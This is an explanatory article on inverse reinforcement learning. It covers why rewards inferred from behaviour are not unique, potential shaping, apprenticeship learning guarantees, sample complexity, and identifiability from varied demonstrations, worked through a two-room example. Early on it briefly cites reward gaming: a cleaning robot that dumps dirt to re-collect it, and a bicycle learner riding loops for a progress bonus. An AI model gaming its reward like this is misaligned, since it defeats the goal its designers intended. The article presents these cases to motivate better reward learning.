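# Learning human values from behaviour: why rewards are not unique and what the theory guarantees

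## What it means to infer a reward from behaviour, and why the answer is not unique

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. An observer watches a driver, a doctor or a foraging animal and looks for a reward function that would explain the choices. A reward function represents the agent's goals by giving a number to each situation and action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function written by a programmer, and an algorithm then searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

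The inverse problem interests AI safety researchers because writing reward functions by hand often goes wrong. A cleaning robot that earns reward for the dirt it collects can score highest by tipping the dirt out and collecting it again. Gleave and Toyer (2022) note that even pushing a peg into a hole using only camera images needs a non-trivial reward function, and that most real tasks need far more complicated ones. If a machine could learn the reward from people's behaviour, nobody would have to write human values down. This works only if the behaviour determines the reward, and in general it does not, even with unlimited data on an expert who never makes a mistake.

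### States, policies and values

Nearly all of the theory uses one model of acting over time, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics (the chance of each next state after each action), a starting state, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In its most general form, the reward R(s, a, s′) depends on the state s, the action a and the next state s′. Many papers let it depend on the state alone, or on the state and action, and this choice affects which rewards can explain the same behaviour.

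A house with two rooms, A and B, illustrates most of the difficulties. At each step, a person in the house can stay or move to the other room, and moving always succeeds. The person likes B, so the reward is 1 for each step spent in B and 0 for each step in A. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward one step away is multiplied by 0.9, a reward two steps away by 0.81, and so on.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onwards. Someone who stays in B forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Someone who moves from A to B at once gets nothing on the first step and then the same 10 one step later, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. No policy does better, so the optimal values are 9 in A and 10 in B.

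It helps to score single actions as well. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and following the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = average over next states s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Under the optimal policy, moving out of A is worth 9, and staying one step longer is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. In B, staying is worth 10 and leaving is worth 1 + 8.1 = 9.1. In either room, the wrong action is therefore worth 0.9 less than the right one.

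A policy's regret is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy. Starting from A, a person who never moves collects 0 and has a regret of 9. A person who moves at every step, in and out of B, collects about 4.7 and has a regret of about 4.3. Regret is usually the most important measure for alignment, because a learned reward function can contain strange numbers and still do no harm if the policy that maximises it has low regret under the true reward.

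### The inverse problem and its origins

An observer trying to infer a reward from behaviour knows the states, the actions, the dynamics and the discount factor, sees the policy of a person called the expert, and has to recover the reward R. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put roughly this problem to machine learning researchers in 1998, but it is older. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the coefficients of the quadratic cost it was minimising. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s, first for one-off choices and then, in Sargent's 1978 work, for hiring decisions that unfold over time.

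In economics, this work led to dynamic discrete choice models, in which people choose repeatedly from a short list of options and consider the future consequences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the literature in both economics and machine learning, and describes how Rust extended McFadden's models of single choices to repeated choices in 1987. In machine learning, Andrew Ng and Russell first formalised the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They saw it as a way to teach a machine a skill by demonstration and to find out what a natural system is optimising.

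Economists infer preferences instead of simply copying behaviour because a pattern fitted to past behaviour is a poor guide to a new situation, whereas preferences should carry over. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The tax had varied too little for economists to extrapolate from past changes, so they estimated what Danish car owners want and then computed what those owners would do under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise tax revenue and cut carbon emissions. The largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to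 24%.

These uses place different requirements on the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward used for imitation need not match what the demonstrator wanted, as long as it helps with the imitation, whereas a reward used to learn someone's preferences must match them. Value alignment mostly has the second aim, so it usually faces the stricter requirement.

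### Three models of how reward turns into behaviour

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are linked, which researchers call a behavioural model. Skalse and Abate treat three such models as standard because most algorithms in the field assume one of them.

The simplest assumption is that the expert is optimal: in every state they take only actions with the highest Q. If two actions tie, the expert may take either, and the observer infers nothing from how often they take each. In the two rooms, an optimal expert always goes to B and stays there.

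People make mistakes, so a second model lets the expert take worse actions sometimes. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses action a in state s with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ)

where Q is the optimal Q, the sum runs over all actions a′, and the temperature λ controls how random the expert is. In the two rooms the right action beats the wrong one by 0.9. With λ = 1 the expert therefore picks the right action with odds of exp(0.9), or about 2.5 to 1, which is 71% of the time. With λ = 0.1 they almost never slip, and with a very large λ they might as well toss a coin. Ramachandran and Amir, who worked on the problem in 2007, used noise of this kind to turn the expert's actions into evidence, and computed a probability distribution over reward functions where earlier methods had picked one.

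The third model, maximum causal entropy, builds the randomness into the goal. The expert maximises

average of Σ γᵗ [R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + λH(π(sₜ))]

where H is the entropy of the choice, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. The solution has the same softmax form as before, π(a | s) = exp(Qλ(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Qλ(s, a′)/λ), but with a "soft" Q in place of the optimal one:

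Qλ(s, a) = average over s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γλ log Σ exp(Qλ(s′, a′)/λ)]

The two models differ in how the expert looks ahead. A Boltzmann-rational expert may choose a worse action now, but scores each action as if all its later choices will be optimal. A maximum-entropy expert takes into account that its later choices will also be random, so it favours plans where a mistake does less harm. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route that is slightly quicker, but only if every connection works out. An optimal traveller might take the connections, while one who expects to make mistakes takes the direct train. In the two rooms, both models happen to give 71% at λ = 1.

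The economists' model reaches the same formula from different assumptions. Its expert never makes mistakes. Each option carries a random bonus that the expert can see and the observer cannot, and the expert picks the best option once the bonus is included. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with mean zero and unit scale, this model and the maximum-entropy model with λ = 1 have the same Q and the same policy. No record of states and actions, however long, can distinguish them. This is already a small failure of identification, because we cannot tell whether the 29% of wrong turns in the two rooms are noise, as in the maximum-entropy model, or occasions when the person really did prefer to be elsewhere, as in the economists' model.

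Real people do not fit any of the three models exactly, and the implications of their irrationality are a separate dispute. The problem described below arises even for an expert who fits the model perfectly.

### When does a reward make a policy optimal?

Ng and Russell answered this for an optimal expert and a reward that depends only on the state. A policy is optimal exactly when no single change of action, in any state, would improve it. Since the expert receives the reward R(s) whatever it does in s, changing its action matters only because it can change which states follow. So the expert's action must lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

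To write this down, let Pπ be the table of transition probabilities under the expert's policy and Pa the table for someone who always takes action a. The requirement is PπV ≥ PaV, state by state. The values themselves satisfy V = R + γPπV, which solves to V = (I − γPπ)⁻¹R, with I the identity matrix. Putting the second into the first gives

(Pπ − Pa)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same approach to the proof. The version here, which works for any policy, appears in slides from Brown University (2024).

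The condition is a list of linear inequalities, and R = 0 satisfies all of them for any policy, because it makes the left-hand side zero. When every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, including the expert's, so Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this solution degenerate. Any other constant reward also satisfies the inequalities, because it makes all states equally valuable and the differences vanish. Excluding constant rewards does little to narrow the choice. Komanduru and Honorio show that whenever some reward makes the expert's policy strictly better than the alternatives, infinitely many do, even if we count rewards that differ only in scale as the same.

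In the two-room example, we can solve the inequalities by hand. The expert's policy gives V(B) = 10R(B) and V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B). Heading for B is optimal when V(B) ≥ V(A), which reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). However long the observer watches the expert, they learn only that B is at least as good as A.

Ng and Russell proposed breaking the tie by choosing, among the rewards that pass, one that makes the expert's policy beat the alternatives by a wide margin. In the form that Komanduru and Honorio give, the program adds up the margin over the states, subtracts a penalty for large rewards and caps the size of each reward. For the two rooms, with a cap of 1 and a light penalty, it returns −1 for A and +1 for B. With a heavy penalty it returns zero for both, which is the degenerate solution again. The true reward was 0 for A and 1 for B. All three rewards fit the behaviour equally well, so the result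 depends entirely on the tie-break and its settings.

The first of those answers is harmless because −1 and +1 are 0 and 1 doubled and lowered by 1. With two states and rewards that depend only on the state, every reward that strictly favours B is the true one multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. This no longer holds once the reward can also depend on actions and next states.

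### Where the ambiguity comes from

The mildest ambiguities come from shifting or scaling the reward. Adding the same constant to every reward changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the expert behaves as before. Multiplying every reward by a positive number preserves the ranking of policies, so an optimal expert's behaviour does not reveal the scale. A softmax expert's behaviour does, if the observer knows λ. In the two rooms, doubling the reward doubles the loss from a wrong turn to 1.8, and at λ = 1 the expert chooses correctly 86% of the time instead of 71%. But observers rarely know λ, and doubling the reward and the temperature together leaves the behaviour unchanged.

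Potential shaping is more serious. Pick any function Φ that gives a number, called a potential, to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for going from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that optimal policies stay optimal. The reason is that the additions cancel along any path:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

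Only the potential of the starting state survives, and no policy can change where it starts. (Adding a constant to all rewards is the special case in which Φ is the same everywhere. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −10 in every state adds 1 to every reward.)

The three wanted to know which hints a programmer could safely add to a reward to speed up learning, not how to infer a reward from behaviour. Careless hints had produced some odd results. One program, learning to ride a bicycle with a bonus for progress towards the goal, rode in a loop and kept collecting the bonus. A bonus based on a potential prevents this, because a trip round a loop earns no net bonus. Such a bonus is safe to add because it doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, and for the same reason an observer can't detect it by watching optimal behaviour.

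The result goes back at least to work by Porteus in 1975, according to the course notes *Reward Shaping*. The 1999 paper added a partial converse by showing that, apart from rescaling, shaping is the only change that preserves optimal policies whatever the dynamics are. When the dynamics are known, other changes also preserve optimal policies, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set for each task.

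Next-state redistribution, one of these others, moves reward between the states an action might lead to while keeping the action's average reward the same. It doesn't change the expert's choices because they depend only on that average. Suppose the door of room A sticks, and an attempt to move succeeds only 80% of the time. A reward of 1 for trying has the same average as a reward of 1.25 for getting through and nothing for failing, or a reward of 5 for failing and nothing for getting through. All three produce identical behaviour under all three behavioural models unless someone fixes the door, which would make their averages differ. The reward for a transition that never happens can take any value without affecting behaviour. If staying in A never leads to B, for example, the reward for that transition could be a million.

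Redistribution is easy to miss because many papers write the reward as R(s, a), which already averages over next states. This loses nothing when the environment is fixed, but the average is valid only for the dynamics used to compute it, so Skalse and Abate keep the next state in the formula.

Behaviour also reveals little about states that the expert never visits. Cao and colleagues note that an observer can estimate a policy from a record of behaviour only if every state keeps appearing in it. Softmax experts meet this condition given enough time, because they occasionally try every action and so reach every state that the dynamics allow. An optimal expert may not. If a third room C opened off B and the expert never entered it, the observer could conclude that C was not worth the trip, but could not tell whether it was slightly dull or deadly. That difference matters if a machine is going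 to act on the learned reward.

The remaining ambiguity depends on the behavioural model, and Skalse and Abate give exact answers for an observer who sees the whole policy. Two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, next-state redistribution and positive rescaling. Either kind of softmax expert, with known λ, determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution alone. For the maximum-entropy expert, Cao and colleagues write out the full set of possible rewards, with one for each possible value function. With either expert, every reward that remains possible ranks policies correctly in the environment where the observer learned it, so picking the wrong one does no harm there.

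An optimal expert reveals much less about the reward, because its behaviour stays the same as long as the best actions remain best. If we change the true reward in the two-room example by replacing the 1 for moving out of B with −100, the best policy is still to go to B and stay, so an optimal expert behaves exactly as before. But the order of the other policies changes. Under the true reward, someone who starts in A does better to shuttle between the rooms than never to leave A, by 4.7 to 0. Under the altered reward, shuttling is much worse than never leaving A. A machine that learned the altered reward would show the error only if the best policy were unavailable and it had to choose another. A softmax expert would behave differently under the two rewards, because under the altered one it would almost never leave B.

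### The two rooms under a different reward

Shaping can change the meaning of a reward, even though the algebra looks harmless. If Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10 in the original two rooms, where the door works, moving from A to B now earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Staying in B earns 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0, and leaving B earns 1 + 0 − 10 = −9.

| Room and action | True reward | Shaped reward | Q under true reward | Q under shaped reward |
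|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| A, move | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B, stay | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B, move | 1 | −9 | 9.1 | −0.9 |

The gap between the right and the wrong action is 0.9 in each room under both rewards. Under either reward, an optimal expert goes to B and stays there, while a Boltzmann-rational expert with λ = 1 chooses the right action 71% of the time, as does a maximum-entropy expert. We could not tell the two rewards apart from any amount of data on this person in this house.

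Yet the two rewards give very different accounts of what the person wants. The true reward is for being in B. The shaped reward is 9 for entering B, 0 for staying there, and −9 for leaving. Someone who read the shaped reward as a description of values would conclude that this person enjoys entering the room, dislikes leaving it, and is indifferent to staying in it.

A reward can also be defined from the expert's behaviour alone, without reference to the rooms. For an optimal expert, give a reward of 1 for whatever the expert does in each state and 0 for anything else. Following the expert then earns the maximum at every step, so the expert's policy is optimal. Cao and colleagues allow any positive rewards for the expert's actions, which is slightly too broad. If leaving A earns 100 and staying in B earns 1, the best policy is to move back and forth between the rooms. For a maximum-entropy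 expert with λ = 1, Rawat and Rust point to the reward log π(a | s), the logarithm of the probability with which the expert takes each action. In the two rooms, this is −0.34 for heading to B or staying there and −1.24 for the opposite. It fits the behaviour perfectly and equals the true reward after shaping, with the expert's own value function as the potential. Taken literally, however, it describes a person who only wants to go on acting as they usually do. Rawat and Rust add that rewards which fit equally well can predict different behaviour once the dynamics change, which is the situation that made the reward worth learning.

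## The view that matching the expert is enough

One response to this ambiguity is that it often does no harm. If we only want a machine to do the expert's job as well as the expert, in the same environment, we need a good policy, and it doesn't matter which of the many possible rewards produced it. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee. Their main example was driving, which involves trading off considerations such as speed, distance from other cars and choice of lane. Abbeel and Ng knew how to drive but doubted that they could write down how much each consideration should count. Textbooks still teach their method, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents it as the answer to reward ambiguity.

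### Why matching totals is enough

Suppose that the reward depends on k features of the state, such as being in the right-hand lane or touching another car, and that each feature φ takes a value between 0 and 1. The reward is a weighted sum, R(s) = w·φ(s). The learner knows the features but not the weights w, whose absolute values add up to at most 1. For any policy π, we can total each feature over time, with the usual discounting:

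μ(π) = average of Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)

Abbeel and Ng call these totals feature expectations. Because the reward is linear in the features, the value of a policy is simply w·μ(π). If the learner's totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's totals μ(E), then

|value of learner − value of expert| = |w·(μ(π) − μ(E))| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ(E)‖ ≤ ε

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds because weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1 form a vector of length at most 1. The argument doesn't depend on which weights are the true ones, so the bound holds for all weights that meet this condition.

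In the two-room house, let the features be "in A" and "in B". An expert who starts in A and goes straight to B has totals of 1 and 9. A learner with totals of 1.2 and 8.8 earns within 0.2 of what the expert earns, whether the person loves B or hates it. (If they hate it, both do badly.)

### Guessing rewards in order to find a policy

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reaches matching totals by repeatedly guessing at the reward:

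1. Pick any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights.
5. Compute the new policy's totals, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

Suppose the first policy in the two rooms is never to leave A, which gives totals of 10 for A and 0 for B. The weights that most favour the expert are −0.71 for A and +0.71 for B, with a margin of 12.7. The best policy for those weights is to go to B and stay, which matches the expert exactly, so the margin drops to zero and the algorithm stops. It has matched the expert without finding the true reward, which is 0 for A and 1 for B.

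Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the procedure as a zero-sum game between an imitator and a judge who tries to tell the imitator from the expert. If the judge learned to catch only the imitator's latest strategy, the game could cycle forever, so step 2 compares the expert with all the earlier policies.

When the algorithm stops, it has a list of policies, and for any weights at least one of them does within ε of the expert. A person can inspect the list and choose one, or the machine can pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average totals as close as possible to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version, the projection method, which keeps a running mixture of policies and uses the direction from the mixture's totals to the expert's as the next weights. They prove that both versions stop after a number of rounds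 that grows roughly in proportion to k.

They tried the method in a driving simulator with 15 features. One of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, and the algorithm reproduced all five. In one style, the goal was to hit as many cars as possible; the demonstrator was in collision about 12% of the time and the learned driver about 13%.

### How many demonstrations does it take?

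The learner has to estimate the expert's totals from a limited number n of recorded trajectories. Abbeel and Ng show that the learned policy comes within ε of the expert, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

n ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

The logarithm is there because all k estimates must be accurate at the same time. The factor k comes from the way errors combine: small errors in k separate totals can add up to a distance √k times as large as any one of them, and the required n grows with the square of that √k.

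With 15 features, a discount factor of 0.9, a 5% chance of failure and an acceptable loss of 1 out of a largest possible value of 10, the formula gives 3,000 × log(600), or about 19,200 trajectories. Halving the acceptable loss raises this to about 77,000, while doubling the number of features raises it to about 42,500. The formula doesn't depend on the number of states, which is the method's main attraction in large environments.

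These figures are worst cases. In a test on a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 64 features, Abbeel and Ng found that a few trajectories brought the learner close to the expert's performance. A learner that copied the expert's action in cells that appeared in the demonstrations, and acted at random elsewhere, needed far more trajectories.

### Doing better than the expert

In 2007, Syed and Schapire pointed out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that the guarantee keeps the learner's performance close to the expert's, whether the expert is good or bad. If the expert performs badly, a learner that matches the expert's totals will perform almost as badly.

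"A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning" (Syed and Schapire, 2007) changes the aim from matching the expert to outperforming the expert. The apprentice chooses a policy, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the weights that make the apprentice look worst compared with the expert. The weights can't be negative, so the programmer has to define each feature such that more of it is better ("not in collision" instead of "in collision"). The apprentice can always do at least as well as the expert. If the opponent had to choose the weights first, the apprentice could reply with the best policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of play doesn't affect the result if the apprentice may randomise over policies, so the same guarantee holds when the apprentice chooses first.

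The apprentice can be sure of a gain only if some policy beats the expert on every feature. Syed and Schapire's algorithm starts with equal weights and computes the best policy for them. It then shifts weight from features on which the apprentice is ahead of the expert to those on which it lags, and repeats. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of k. So does the number of demonstrations, because Syed and Schapire measure the worst error in any one feature's total instead of the combined distance. For 1,500 features and the other settings above, Abbeel and Ng's formula requires 3.3 million trajectories and Syed and Schapire's requires about 20,000. Syed and Schapire believe that their analysis of the number of demonstrations would apply to the older algorithm too.

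They compared the two methods in a similar driving simulator:

| Demonstration | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, indifferent to collisions | Expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Abbeel and Ng's projection method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Syed and Schapire's method | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Slow, tries to crash | Expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Abbeel and Ng's projection method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
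| | Syed and Schapire's method | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Syed and Schapire's method | Medium | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the apprentice drove the same way after watching a terrible driver as it did with no demonstration, so the only information it had about good driving was the programmer's decision that speed is good and crashes are bad. When the programmer isn't sure whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its opposite. But doing this for every feature reduces the guaranteed gain to zero, and the method goes back to mimicking the expert. Improving on the expert therefore depends on someone specifying part of the values by hand, which inverse reinforcement learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

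### Choosing among the policies that match

Many policies can have the same totals, and Abbeel and Ng's method has no principled way to choose between them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the most random one. Among all the probability distributions over paths that match the expert's totals, they take the one with the highest entropy, on the grounds that any other would add preferences for which the data give no evidence. When actions have certain outcomes, the solution is

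P(path) ∝ exp(θ·f(path))

where f(path) holds the path's feature totals and θ the learned weights. This is the maximum-entropy expert of the previous section, with the temperature absorbed into the weights.

To fit θ, the algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the probability of each action in each state, then forwards to find how often the model visits each state. It compares the model's feature totals with the expert's and raises the weight of any feature the expert collects more of. The totals match at the solution, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still applies. When outcomes are uncertain, the 2008 method is an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour.

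The choice between softmax models affects the predictions. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first road. Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann-rational model gives each first road a probability of one half, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get one quarter each. In data covering more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, the maximum-entropy model predicted routes that shared 78.8% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 77.3% for the Boltzmann model and 72.4% for always predicting the fastest route.

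### Faster learning, and by which measure

In earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning, the error fell as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving it took four times as many demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two measures of error fall as 1/n for maximum-entropy methods with linear rewards. At that rate, four times as many demonstrations cut the error to a quarter.

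One measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages over the expert's trajectories the logarithm of how much more probable each one is under the expert's policy than under the learned policy. It is zero when the two policies behave identically. If the dynamics are deterministic and the problem is well specified, meaning that the expert is a maximum-entropy expert for some reward of the assumed form, the average divergence is about k/(2n) for large n, where k is the number of features and n is the number of expert trajectories. With 15 features and 1,000 trajectories, this is 0.0075. If no reward of that form fits the expert, the 1/n rate applies to how far the divergence exceeds that of the best available fit.

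The other measure is the squared error in the weights, (θ̂ − θ)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ), where θ̂ is the estimate and H is the curvature of the function that the algorithm minimises. The curvature is high in directions where changing the weights would change behaviour a lot, and zero where it would not change behaviour at all. Potential shaping, for example, adds nothing to this error. The theorem therefore concerns only the part of the reward that behaviour determines, so it is consistent with rewards not being unique. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, in the well-specified deterministic case, no method can make this squared error fall faster than 1/n. It is still unknown whether any practical algorithm makes the best use of the data when the dynamics are random.

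The faster rate doesn't carry over to the reward that the learner loses compared with the expert. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound on that loss still falls as 1/√n. When a squared error falls as 1/n, the error itself falls as 1/√n. Converting the divergence into lost reward also takes a square root when the expert's choices are partly random, as a softmax expert's are. With a hundred times as many demonstrations, the divergence shrinks a hundredfold but the bound on lost reward shrinks only tenfold. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) later obtained fast rates in both demonstrations and the learner's own practice runs, but for an objective with added penalties on the policy and the reward. They note that this result does not directly give the same rate for the gap between learner and expert without those penalties.

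### Would copying the actions do as well?

If we only want to match the expert, we could skip inferring the reward and train a model to predict the expert's action in each state. This use of supervised learning is called behaviour cloning. It doesn't require knowing the environment's dynamics or practising in the environment.

The traditional objection is that small mistakes compound. If a learner walking along a cliff has a 0.1% chance of falling at each step and can never climb back, it loses on average about 5 steps of reward over 100 steps and about 370 over 1,000. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, proved that for an error of ε per step over T steps, the loss can grow as εT² for methods that only see the expert's recorded states, but grows no faster than εT for methods that match reward totals. A learner that matches totals practises in the environment,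 so its totals reflect any time it spends at the bottom of the cliff.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning is better than this suggests. They asked how likely the learner is to depart from the expert at any point in a trajectory, since a single departure can cost at most R, the largest possible total reward. If the expert is deterministic and the learner minimises the logarithmic loss (the usual loss for training language models), then with probability at least 1 − δ the lost reward is at most

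8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The length of the task has no separate effect as long as the same rule governs every step. For experts who choose partly at random, the loss falls as 1/√n in the worst case. Without further assumptions about the policies, no imitation method can improve on that rate, even if it can ask the expert questions along the way.

So inverse reinforcement learning does not, in general, need less data than cloning. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that the better method is the one whose model is simpler. Learning a reward works better when simple goals lead to complicated behaviour, as in the grid, where 64 weights determined the right action in 16,384 cells. If the expert instead follows a simple rule that no reward of the assumed form would produce, cloning is better. They add that in some continuous control problems, cloning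 errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, while matching avoids this if the true reward belongs to the assumed class.

### Where the guarantee stops

The argument depends on the list of features. If the reward computed from these features is off by up to 0.1 in each state, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the value of any policy can be off by up to 1, and the comparison between learner and expert by up to 2, on a scale where the maximum is 10. More demonstrations don't reduce this error. Abbeel and Ng note that a separate feature for every state and action could represent any reward, but the number of demonstrations needed rises with the number of features. On their grid, using one feature per cell would raise the bound on demonstrations from about 100,000 trajectories to about 44 million, if the allowed loss is a tenth of the maximum value. The learner would also have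 to match how often the expert visits each cell, which is close to copying the expert.

The guarantee also compares the learner with the expert, not with the best policy. Suppose the person in the two-room house keeps wandering in and out of B, although they would be happier staying there. Their regret is 4.3, and a learner that matches them perfectly has the same regret. Syed and Schapire's method would make the learner go to B and stay there if the programmer specified that time in B is good, but to specify this the programmer must already know what the person wants.

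Finally, the totals depend on the dynamics. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the outcomes of actions, can make a learned policy unusable. This warning does not establish whether a recovered reward would remain useful after such changes when a policy would not.

These limits are tolerable for a machine that drives a car about as well as a careful driver on the same roads, but they are much more serious for a system meant to exceed human ability, because people cannot demonstrate what no human can do. Such a system will have options the expert lacked, leading to states the expert never visited. The expert's totals for those states are zero, so a learner that matches the totals avoids them, which is cautious but gives up most of the benefit of the extra ability. The alternative is for the system to use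 all its abilities to maximise the reward defined by the weights that the algorithm found along the way. Abbeel and Ng's theory guarantees nothing about those weights, so this use would require the reward itself to be correct.

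## The view that varied demonstrations can determine the reward

A learner that only matches the expert's behaviour does not learn the expert's reward. More ambitious work tries to recover the reward by observing the expert in more than one situation. Cao and colleagues proved the central theorem in 2021. It assumes that the expert is a maximum-entropy expert, that the observer knows the expert's temperature λ, and that the reward f(s, a) depends on the state and the action.

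### One unknown number per state

Let V(s) be the soft value of a state, λ log Σ exp(Qλ(s, a)/λ). The softmax formula for the expert's policy then becomes λ log π(a | s) = Qλ(s, a) − V(s). Since Qλ is the immediate reward plus the discounted average of V at the next state, we can solve for the reward:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × (average of V(s′) over next states)

With unlimited data, the observer knows everything on the right except V. Cao and colleagues prove that the policy does not constrain V. If V is replaced with any function v that gives a number to each state, the formula produces the only reward whose soft value function is v and whose best policy is π.

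Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only k − 1 independent numbers per state, or n(k − 1) in all. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state. The two-room house has four rewards and two independent observed probabilities, so two numbers, v(A) and v(B), remain undetermined.

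### Swapping the actions in one room

Now suppose that someone swaps the effects of the two actions in room A, so that choosing "stay" takes the person to B and choosing "move" leaves them in A. Room B works as before. The person knows about the change and still gets 1 for each step in B and 0 for each step in A. At λ = 1 they now choose "stay" in A 71% of the time, where they used to choose "move". Let w be the unknown value function in the altered house. The formula gives two descriptions of the same four rewards:

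| Room and action | Original house | Altered house |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −1.24 + 0.1v(A) | −0.34 + w(A) − 0.9w(B) |
| A, move | −0.34 + v(A) − 0.9v(B) | −1.24 + 0.1w(A) |
| B, stay | −0.34 + 0.1v(B) | −0.34 + 0.1w(B) |
| B, move | −1.24 + v(B) − 0.9v(A) | −1.24 + w(B) − 0.9w(A) |

The two columns must agree in every row. The third row gives w(B) = v(B), and the fourth then gives w(A) = v(A). Substituting these into the first row gives v(B) = v(A) + 1, and the second row adds no further constraint. The true values also differ by 1, so any error in v must be the same in both rooms. The value v(A) is still unknown, and changing it adds the same constant to all four rewards. The observer has learned that a step in B is worth 1 more than a step in A, whichever action the person takes.

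The shaped reward from the first section, which gave 9 for moving out of A and −9 for moving out of B, fitted the behaviour in the original house perfectly, but it fails badly here. Someone who really received 9 for every "move" in A would now choose "move" there forever, collecting 9 a step without leaving the room. They would even accept a reward of −9 to get out of B and start doing this.

Cao and colleagues' general theorem covers two softmax experts who share a reward but differ in their dynamics, their discount factor or both. The reward is determined up to a constant if the two environments are "value-distinguishing". This means that the equations

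v(s) − γ × (average of v(s′)) = w(s) − γ̃ × (average of w(s′))

for all states and actions, with each average taken under that environment's own dynamics, have no solution in which both v and w vary between states. There are nk equations and only 2n unknowns, so the condition usually holds if the actions have varied enough effects.

A second discount factor can help distinguish between rewards, as a second house can. One policy reveals only the sum of immediate reward and future value, and a less patient person gives future value less weight in that sum. With a discount factor of 0.5 in the original house, a person picks the right action 62% of the time under the true reward and 99% of the time under the shaped reward.

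Cao and colleagues tested this on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. Given one policy with a discount factor of 0.95, their algorithm reproduced the behaviour almost exactly but returned wrong rewards from all six starting points. After they added a policy with a discount factor of 0.25, it recovered the reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

### Checking whether two environments are enough

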